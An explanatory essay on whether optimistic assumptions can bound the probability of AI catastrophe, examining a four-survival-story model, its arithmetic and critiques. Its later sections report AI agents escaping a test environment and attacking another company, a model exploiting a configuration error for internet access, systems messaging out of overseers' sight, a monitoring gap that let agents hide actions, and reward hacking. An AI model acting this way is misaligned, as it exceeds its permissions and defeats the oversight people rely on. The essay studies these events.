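# Can Optimistic Assumptions Put a Lower Bound on the Probability of AI Catastrophe?

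## What is a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe?

A lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe is a number that this probability does not fall below. Writers define the catastrophe differently, from the death of a large share of humanity to human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Estimates, informally called P(doom), are instead degrees of belief, and they range from zero to near certainty. Some writers have tried to set a lower bound by making optimistic assumptions about every safeguard and then calculating the chance that all of them fail together. They argue that even under these assumptions, the risk is too large to ignore.

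The lower bound depends on the probabilities an optimist assigns. Suppose two people agree on four developments, any one of which would keep humanity safe. The first person gives each development a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, so the probability that all four fail is 1/16, or about 6%. The second gives each a 10% chance, so the probability that all four fail is one in 10,000. The first estimate is 625 times the second. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes both calculations and calls the first person a "moderate optimist" and the second a strong one.

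### Credences and how they combine

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Risk scientists use credences when frequencies are unavailable, and comparing them to coin flips makes them easier to interpret. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. She thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip. On the same scale, 6% is about as likely as four heads in a row, and one in ten thousand is slightly less likely than thirteen in a row. The assessor should also describe the knowledge behind her range and how strong it is, because a 25% based on long experience looks the same as one based on a guess.

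An everyday case shows how credences combine. A woman wants to know how likely she is to come home tomorrow and have no way into her flat. She forgets her keys one day in twenty, and the neighbour who keeps her spare set is out one day in five. It is tempting to multiply the two and get 1%. But she mostly forgets her keys on hurried mornings before a holiday, when the neighbour tends to travel as well, so on the days when she forgets them the neighbour is out half the time. That one half is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(B|A). The multiplication rule needs it:

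P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The chance that she has forgotten her keys and the neighbour is away is therefore 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%. She could use the neighbour's usual one-in-five chance of being away only if forgetting her keys were unrelated to whether the neighbour was away.

"Keys forgotten and neighbour out" is a conjunction, and a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. The lock might also jam, say one day in a hundred. Now there are two routes to the same bad evening, and "either route" is a disjunction, which is never less probable than any of its parts. Its rule is:

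P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the jam has nothing to do with the keys, her total comes to just under 3.5%.

Models of AI catastrophe can also be conjunctive or disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, in which six conditions must all hold, with Nate Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Both are simplifications, and a real disaster can mix the two, as the flat does. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes the disjunctive view. It sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, every one of which humanity has to block. The two optimists above use a conjunction instead, because they count failed safeguards rather than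 available pathways.

### Three meanings of "lower bound"

In the strictest sense, a lower bound is logical, meaning that the true probability cannot be smaller if the inputs are right. The woman's 2.5% is a logical lower bound on her chance of having no way in, whatever else might go wrong with the lock. In symbols, P(A) is at least P(A and B), because A holds whenever A and B both hold. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that the kind of catastrophe he has in mind could happen without all of his premises being true, so the product of the probabilities he gives them is a lower bound on its probability.

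*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula in which the bound is easy to see:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), and p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. The other two are the probabilities that a takeover turns out badly because the AI is not well aligned with human interests or because it is not corrigible (open to human correction). Each of the two terms gives the probability of one path to doom. Anyone who can estimate only p₁p₂p₃ still has a valid lower bound, since the missing term cannot be negative.

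The moderate optimist's 6%, by contrast, is the probability that four particular safeguards all fail, and humanity might still survive in a fifth way that she didn't list. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories* that describing a route to destruction gives a lower bound on the risk, while listing ways to survive gives an upper bound. When people call a number like 6% a lower bound, they usually mean the lowest figure a person can reach while keeping every input defensible. Cappelen and colleagues argue for a lower bound of this kind when they put the risk at 5% or more. The one-in-ten-thousand calculation is mathematically correct, but they reject it because they have raised difficulties for each of the four safeguards, so they find 90% confidence in every one "inappropriate". A reader who thinks these difficulties are weak can go below 5% without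 contradicting herself.

People also treat the lowest answer in a survey as a lower bound, which is by far the weakest use of the term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists published P(doom) figures ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. A lower bound of zero excludes nothing. Without Andreessen, the bound would be LeCun's figure, so it depends on who is on the list. Past accuracy doesn't offer an easy way to discard the low or high answers either. In its large tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

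### What would make a bound meaningful

A lower bound can be valid but useless, like the bound that the probability of AI catastrophe is at least zero. A useful bound meets four conditions: it follows from its inputs, the inputs are defensible, the number does not merely reflect a reluctance to give extreme figures, and the bound could change a decision.

Whether a bound follows from its inputs is a question of logic, and the example of the flat shows the usual mistakes. If the woman multiplies by one in five when she should multiply by one half, she understates her risk, even though both figures she used are correct.

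Inputs are harder to defend, partly because they include the soundness of the argument that connects them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is giving its probability if the calculation is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong optimist estimates a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that her reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 10%. The possible flaw alone contributes 0.1%, ten times her original estimate, and raises her total to about 0.11%. The same doubt weakens a lower bound less. If an argument gives a probability of at least 5% when it is sound, and a person is 80% confident that it is sound, she can still claim at least 4%, whatever she believes about the case in which it fails.

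A lower bound may also come from a habit of avoiding extreme figures. Many people are uncomfortable writing 1% or 99% for anything they know little about. A person who never puts a safeguard's chance of failure below 10% cannot put the chance that all of them fail below one in a hundred with two safeguards, or below one in ten thousand with four. The lower bound then depends on how many safeguards are listed, regardless of the facts about AI. One check is to run the same procedure on a disaster that nobody fears. If four invented safeguards against it also get even odds, and the answer is again 6%, then the 6% comes from writing "one half" whenever the estimator doesn't know.

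A useful lower bound must also be high enough to affect what people do. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström treats a risk as any nonzero probability that something will go wrong. On his account, an argument for existential risk from AI therefore survives even a serious objection, unless the objection reduces the probability to zero. This conclusion is sound, but it would hold even if the probability were one in a trillion, and few people would reorganise an industry over a risk that small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough figures by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warning. When doing nothing is one of the options, somebody has to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The obvious worry is "Pascal's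 mugging", in which a large enough threatened harm would let a tiny probability forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are very far from tiny. The strong optimist disputes exactly this, so the reply needs a defensible lower bound before it can persuade her.

### What the number is a probability of

A bound also needs to specify an outcome, a date and a condition. Changing any of these can change the bound more than a long argument about safeguards would.

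Definitions of AI catastrophe differ considerably in the outcomes they include. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. They insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live scattered over the globe in very different circumstances and even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically reach all of them. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but they leave out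 a future in which AI systems rule politically while allowing people considerable personal freedom. After a critic noted that their definition also omits a future of permanently low welfare, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledged the gap and replied that such definitions are choices, more or less useful for a given purpose.

By the rule for conjunctions, a lower bound on extinction is also a lower bound on existential catastrophe, because extinction is one form of it. The reverse does not hold. A lower bound on mass death is not a lower bound on disempowerment, or vice versa, because a tenth of humanity could die and the rest recover, and humanity could permanently lose its influence while everyone stays alive and prosperous. Forecasts also differ by definition. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the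 median expert gave 20% for a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 6% for extinction. These forecasts cover all causes, not only AI.

A lower bound for an early date holds for every later one, because whatever happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-range forecasting tournaments, gave a median of one in a million for extinction from AI by the end of 2030, according to figures that a reader quotes under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Carlsmith puts existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at more than 10% by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. A steady risk of 0.1% a year, independent from one year to the next, comes to about 0.5% over five years, 7% over seventy-five and 95% over three thousand. Real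 risk need not be steady, and it might fall to almost nothing once people learn to manage powerful systems. Still, a person can consistently hold a very low figure for this decade and a high one for the next three millennia, so a lower bound of 5% over thousands of years is a more modest claim than it sounds.

The remaining choice is whether to assume that powerful AI arrives at all. Cappelen and colleagues ask the reader to imagine someone who is 80% confident that it never will, because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans it. If her overall probability of doom is 5%, and she gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving, then her probability of doom given powerful AI must be 25%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Both figures express the same view, so someone who compares her 5% with another person's conditional 25% will see a disagreement that does not exist. For lower bounds, the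 error that matters is arguing for the conditional figure and then quoting it as the overall one. Getting the overall figure requires multiplying the conditional one by the chance that powerful AI arrives, and that chance needs its own defence.

An overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe also includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more relevant for choosing between safety strategies. If someone estimates 1% because she expects governments to spend heavily on safety, her estimate is not a reason for them to spend less.

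## How does the argument from optimistic assumptions work?

Cappelen and colleagues list the ways humanity could survive AI. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity usually list the steps that lead to disaster instead, and a sceptic can reply that one of the steps is speculative. Cappelen and colleagues begin with a simple argument for doom, which has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. A survival story is a way for a premise to turn out false, and on this approach catastrophe happens only if every survival story fails.

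### The four survival stories

In two of the stories, the first premise is false. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for researchers ever to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories, people do build extremely powerful AI. In alignment, AI systems leave humanity alone because destroying it would not serve their goals. In oversight, some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

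An "extremely powerful" system is one capable of threatening humanity's survival, so a technical plateau requires more than a slowdown in research. Cappelen and colleagues think millions of AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. A technical plateau must also keep AI too weak for a terrorist group to use it to destroy humanity.

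Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that even this would be enough. Even if no single system became very capable, AI could gradually weaken the institutions that people depend on until those institutions collapsed under a shock they could once have absorbed, much as banks ran down their cash reserves before the financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a future would not count as a technical plateau, because the AI in it was powerful enough to cause extinction over a long period. Their reply keeps the definition consistent, but it also makes a technical plateau less plausible. An optimist who is 90% sure that AI research will stall can't simply assign 90% to this story, because it also requires that the systems in use when research stalls could not destroy humanity slowly.

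Their definition of survival is more generous. Almost any future counts, including one in which large numbers of people escape to other planets. The exceptions are extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Cappelen and colleagues would even count a merger of human minds with AI as a special case of alignment. Alignment is also a weaker condition than the word suggests, because AI systems don't have to share human values. A system whose only goal was obscure mathematics would be safe enough if it could pursue that goal without getting in humanity's way. A generous definition of survival lowers the estimated risk, which suits an argument meant to persuade optimists.

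The time frame of a few thousand years raises the estimate again. Some researchers argue that today's language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. They add that accidents have led countries to turn away from technologies such as airships, but no such reaction has yet lasted a thousand years. The long time frame weakens oversight most, because small yearly risks accumulate. They say their challenges also apply to shorter periods, though less strongly.

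### Multiplying the failures

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection in a "Swiss cheese" model, a standard picture of how accidents happen. Each slice of cheese is a barrier and each hole is a way for it to fail, so an accident needs a path through a hole in every slice. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, writes out the formula behind their estimate. With T for technical plateau, C for cultural plateau, A for alignment and O for oversight, it is:

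P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues explain the argument with coin tosses. Humanity tosses up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second coin, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The probability of this is the product of each coin's chance of landing tails, given that all the earlier coins did. This product is the exact probability of doom only if there is no fifth coin, which Dung disputes.

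The stories can overlap because every probability is conditional on the earlier failures. For example, humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might serve. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which gets credit for the rescue. To estimate the chance of staying stranded, one needs the chance that the first company sends no boat and the chance that the second sends none if the first hasn't.

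The conditions also determine what an optimist has to be confident about. Her figure for oversight is the chance that people can detect and disable AI systems that are extremely powerful, that no ban has prevented, and whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be much harder to control. Giving oversight a 90% chance under these conditions is therefore a bolder claim than saying that it generally works.

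Grossi thinks even a 50% chance of successful oversight, the last coin, may be too high. One of the best ways to control powerful AI may be to have other AI systems watch it, which works only if those systems are aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of working in general, and half of that chance comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those methods are useless and the chance of success falls to 25%. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Grossi divides the methods evenly because he has no information favouring either kind, so his example supports raising the figure but is weaker evidence for how much to raise it.

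He also describes how an attempted ban could backfire. In his scenario, funding for AI research disappears after an accident, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the people who must control it have only outdated methods. The formula accounts for this only if the optimist lowers her figure for oversight for the case where a ban fails.

### Five imaginary estimators

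Cappelen and colleagues apply the formula to five imaginary people. The table gives the chance each person assigns to each story, assuming the stories above it have failed, and the resulting probability that humanity is destroyed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
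| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.61%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** |

Each column's risk is the product of its chances of failure, each of which is 100% minus the chance of success. The alignment fan's chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%. (The original caption multiplies the chances of success instead, but the results in the table are correct.) She gives alignment a 50% chance and oversight 40%, but her risk is still this high because she thinks both plateaus are unlikely. Even the cultural plateau fan gives a ban only a 30% chance.

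Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. The optimist puts the probability of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34.39%, a difference of a factor of about 2.9. The factor of 6,561 compares their probabilities of destruction, which are 0.01% for the optimist and 65.61% for the pessimist. The pessimist thinks each of the four stories is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, and 9⁴ is 6,561.

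The other mistake concerns a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that her probability of doom is between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, since 0.95⁴ is about 81%, but the lower one should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. She would reach 24% only if she gave each story a 30% chance. Neither mistake affects the claim that the risk is at least 5%.

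### The premise behind "at least 5%"

Cappelen and colleagues conclude from these calculations that modest disagreements about the stories produce enormous disagreements about the probability of doom, and that there is a significant chance of doom, "say at least 5%". The second conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic alone, which is also consistent with the strong optimist's 0.01%. It also depends on their claim that 90% confidence in every story is unreasonable.

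They support this claim by raising difficulties for each story: AI is attracting a great deal of talent and money, rivals racing to develop AI would have to agree to a ban, AI systems would compete with people for resources and control, and every safeguard depends on something fallible. The strength of the argument for 5% depends on how much these difficulties should lower an optimist's confidence.

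The optimist's 90% would have to fall a long way to bring her probability of doom up to 5%. If she gives each story an 80% chance of succeeding, her probability of doom is 0.16%. At 70% it is 0.8%, and at 60% it is still only 2.6%. It reaches 5% when she gives each story a chance of about 53%. To defend a lower bound of 5%, Cappelen and colleagues must therefore show that it is unreasonable to give each story even a slightly higher chance than that, once the earlier ones have failed.

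High confidence in a single story can also bring the estimate below 5%. Someone who gives the alignment story a 90% chance and the other three even odds gets a probability of catastrophe of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25%. She agrees with the moderate optimist about everything except alignment. An argument against being 90% confident in all four stories does not apply to her, so the lower bound holds only if each story separately faces serious difficulties.

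Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) questions how serious the difficulties for alignment are. Cappelen and colleagues call them "significant challenges" without defining the term, so Svarc proposes that they count as significant only if they make it unreasonable to give alignment a chance of 90% or more. He argues that they don't. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely, and that none of their challenges proves it will fail. One challenge is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. Cappelen and colleagues say it only has to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points.

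This is a sensible defence of the challenge, but it makes the 5% harder to reach. Lowering the strong optimist's confidence in each story by five points, from 90% to 85%, raises her probability of doom from 0.01% to only 0.05%. Cappelen and colleagues offer several challenges to every story, and their effects could add up. But together they would have to lower her confidence in each of the four stories by nearly forty points to raise her probability of doom to 5%.

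Another of their calculations lets the probability differ from story to story. Suppose again that a person is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI from ever arriving. To put the risk of doom at or below 5%, she must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if it does arrive (20% × 25% = 5%). Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists must hold "quite strong attitudes" about the stories.

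These attitudes look less strong when we give each story its own probability. If alignment has a 50% chance of working, and oversight has a 50% chance of working if alignment fails, there is a 75% chance that one of them works. Similarly, an 80% chance of a plateau requires only about a 55% chance for each of the two plateau stories, with the second again conditional on the first failing. The person in the example is therefore very close to the moderate optimist, and the calculation gives her little reason to think that 5% is the lowest defensible figure.

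The calculation is a much bigger problem for people who put the risk near zero. With the same 80% chance of a plateau, a risk of 1% requires 95% confidence in alignment or oversight, and 0.1% requires 99.5%. The strong optimist reaches 0.01% because she is effectively 99% sure of a plateau and 99% sure that humanity would survive without one. An optimist who doesn't make strong claims about alignment and oversight has to make one about the plateaus. If she is 95% sure of a plateau, for example, her estimate of the risk cannot exceed 5%, even if she expects every extremely powerful AI to be fatal.

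### The burden of proof

Cappelen and colleagues think their method has the advantage of shifting the burden of proof. Skeptics of AI risk previously only had to find a weak step in someone else's account of how AI would destroy humanity, but now they have to explain how humanity will survive, and their explanation may be just as speculative.

If the four stories cover all the ways humanity could survive, anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% or less must give at least one story a chance of 90% or more. If each story had more than a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be more than 0.01%. It is reasonable to ask such a person which story they trust so much and why, or to ask them to name a fifth. Pointing to a gap in an argument for doom does not answer the question, because a bad argument for doom is not evidence that humanity is safe.

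The method is less fair to someone who merely doubts that the risk reaches 5%. Vredenburgh describes it as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looking for outcomes in which something saves humanity. Some sceptics reject that assumption because they see no reason why powerful AI would want to destroy humanity. Their view fits under alignment, one of the four stories, but the method requires them to explain why AI would spare humanity, when their complaint is that nobody has explained why AI would destroy it. Such sceptics would also want to examine how the destruction would happen, whether through weapons, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of economic power, which Cappelen and colleagues leave aside.

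Svarc illustrates the complaint by comparing AI systems with nation-states. States pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict. These facts alone would not persuade many people that states will destroy humanity. People would also want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Svarc thinks an argument about AI needs a mechanism too, and that evidence of conflicting goals does not provide one.

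Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence keeps states in check, but that it works only between parties of roughly comparable power, and humanity might be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than itself. They add that over thousands of years states do pose a serious risk of extinction. They also suggest that AI systems might have a motive to harm humanity, because people may treat them badly by constantly replacing them, taking the products of their labour and frustrating most of their goals. These replies partly supply the mechanism that Svarc wanted, but they also amount to a traditional argument for doom, so Cappelen and colleagues have taken on some of the burden of arguing for doom that their method was supposed to shift.

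Dung divides the burden of proof more evenly. He thinks that neither side may treat its view as true until someone disproves it, and that both should be confident only when they have strong arguments. A sceptic who cannot justify 90% for a story has not thereby agreed to 50%. The moderate optimist must justify that number too, and the figure of 6.25% depends on using it four times. Svarc points out that denying each survival story produces a list of doom stories. Someone could therefore start by assuming that humanity will survive and ask the pessimist to defend every item on that list. This would move the burden back to the pessimist without any new evidence about AI.

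## How optimistic can each assumption reasonably be?

Anyone who thinks the risk is small has to put a figure on each safeguard, and a few writers have published theirs. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog did so when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. He names five things that could prevent this and gives the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed:

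- People never build superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training makes the agents safe enough: 70%.
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training did not: 70%.
- The agents give themselves away in a near miss, and people shut them down: 60%.
- The agents are unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist and still finds this figure alarming. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him stage by stage. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) went through a similar list a year after his first attempt, and his estimate rose more than fivefold.

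New evidence may move such figures less than expected. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology, but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. An incident in 2026 affects the probability of catastrophe only if it is evidence about much more powerful systems.

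### AI stops short of dangerous capability

Bentham's Bulldog gives this assumption only a 10% chance. When Harms asked what period that estimate covered, Bentham's Bulldog said it extended into the very distant future. He also counted a global ban among the ways the assumption could come true, so his probability of a purely technical plateau must be below 10%. The strong optimist in the four-story table gave the assumption 90%.

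The strongest argument for a higher figure is that the current approach may have limits nobody has reached yet. Developers might keep improving chatbots without ever producing agents that can carry out long plans. Robins allows for technical dead ends, or a recession like the one after the dot-com boom, but expects progress to resume soon afterwards.

Recent results count against an early plateau. Robins now gives a 5% chance, down from 15%, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at all important intellectual tasks) will not arrive by 2040. He cites better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He also notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

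A sceptic can fairly answer that solving competition problems is very different from running an economy, and that one forecast that proved too low is weak evidence of where progress will end. But these are better arguments for slow progress than for a permanent stop. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 can be very confident that it won't arrive by 2040 and still give the technical plateau a low probability.

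The plateau would also have to begin soon. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool found in much of the software that runs the web. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI discovered it while teams of AI agents were testing the company's own defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If AI research stopped at this level, people who wanted to do damage would already have a useful tool. It would probably not be enough to threaten humanity's survival, but present systems may not be far from ones that could.

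### Humanity halts development

AI companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. Robins reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, signed a statement asking the US government to help set the pace of progress across the industry. On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

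Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after listing its shares on the Nasdaq, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused it.

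An optimist can take some encouragement from this. Two of the leading companies gave up some time, although a common argument against a halt is that no company will do so while its rivals keep going. Anthropic did it when it had new shareholders to satisfy.

But these are short pauses, and the assumption requires a lasting halt. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks and applies to one model, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei warned that the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January. He also thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants a federal law. Under his proposals, companies would assess the risks before each training run, government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that proved too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman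 and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Most of these proposals would regulate the development of more powerful AI without stopping it. A limit on superintelligence comes closer to stopping it, but a flexible limit can be raised, and even a system below the limit might be dangerous. The proposals may help the other safeguards more, because slower development gives researchers more time to work on alignment and monitoring. An optimist who raises her estimates for those safeguards because of the extra time should not also count it as progress towards a ban.

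Governments may also respond to danger by building the technology themselves. Harms thinks that after a serious incident, such as an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, states would probably shut down civilian research and put huge resources into their own projects. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because, according to Robins, it feared that foreign adversaries would use them for catastrophic cyberattacks. This fits a more hopeful view, because the government was willing to act against a company's most advanced products. It also fits Harms's view, because a government worried about its adversaries has a reason to want such systems for itself.

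### AI systems turn out well-disposed

Bentham's Bulldog's low estimate depends mostly on alignment. If ordinary training has a 70% chance of working, and better methods have a 70% chance if it fails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a good case for this kind of confidence. Many arguments for catastrophe begin with instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that an AI system might find power useful and still not pursue it, or might not pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, an argument has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would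 accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong in smaller ways. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad expects language models to make fewer such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

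The refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan described to it. It is weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do over months of unsupervised work. Harms even uses GPT-4o as an example of training gone wrong, because training on human approval made it sycophantic. He worries about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. Such a model may learn to give answers that please people. Harms argues that if slaveholders had supplied the feedback, the model would have learned to defend slavery.

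Harms's criticism of RLHF may be too narrow. A reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods, and Harms conceded that much of his section on it might then fail. He also objects more broadly that today's systems seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. Bentham's Bulldog partly agreed when they spoke, saying that existing models were better described as lacking agency than as nice.

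As AI systems have become better at acting on their own, some have behaved badly. Robins says that they have hacked into outside databases and sent one another messages that human overseers could not see, and that the systems admit these actions are wrong. This evidence, which he calls fairly weak, led him to lower his estimate of the probability that intelligence leads to moral goodness from 30% to 15%. It weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, because the systems apparently understood that their actions were wrong and took them anyway. But it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek control over humanity, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

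Thorstad gives a good reason to doubt that catastrophic power-seeking is the normal result of imperfect training. He claims only that the leading arguments for it fail, which doesn't show that it is rare. An optimist who puts the probability of alignment at 90% also needs positive evidence, and the developers are cautious. According to UA.News, Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety for its next generation of models than it had reached so far.

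### People catch dangerous systems and shut them down

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident is some of the best evidence so far about whether people can detect and stop misbehaving AI systems, though it was not a catastrophe.

Robins had given people a 20% chance of identifying a misaligned AGI and stopping it from taking over. After a year of such incidents, he raised that to 30%. He used to take seriously the possibility that AI would go from harmless to deadly in a single jump, with no time to react. He now thinks the danger is more likely to grow gradually, and he sees companies and officials paying attention. OpenAI's later actions partly support his view. It reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about incidents of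 unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Before it resumed training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

The same events can also be read as a failure of containment. OpenAI had to tell those organisations what its agents had already done. Its research model gained internet access in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In October the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

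These incidents are reassuring if developers will also have time to repair the damage from stronger systems, since each incident would then leave them better prepared. LeCun expects something like this, because new technologies have historically led to new countermeasures. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe, unlike an ordinary security failure, leaves no second chance. If a system were able and inclined to destroy humanity, finding out a week late could be as bad as never finding out. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that people will get warnings, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat such a system.

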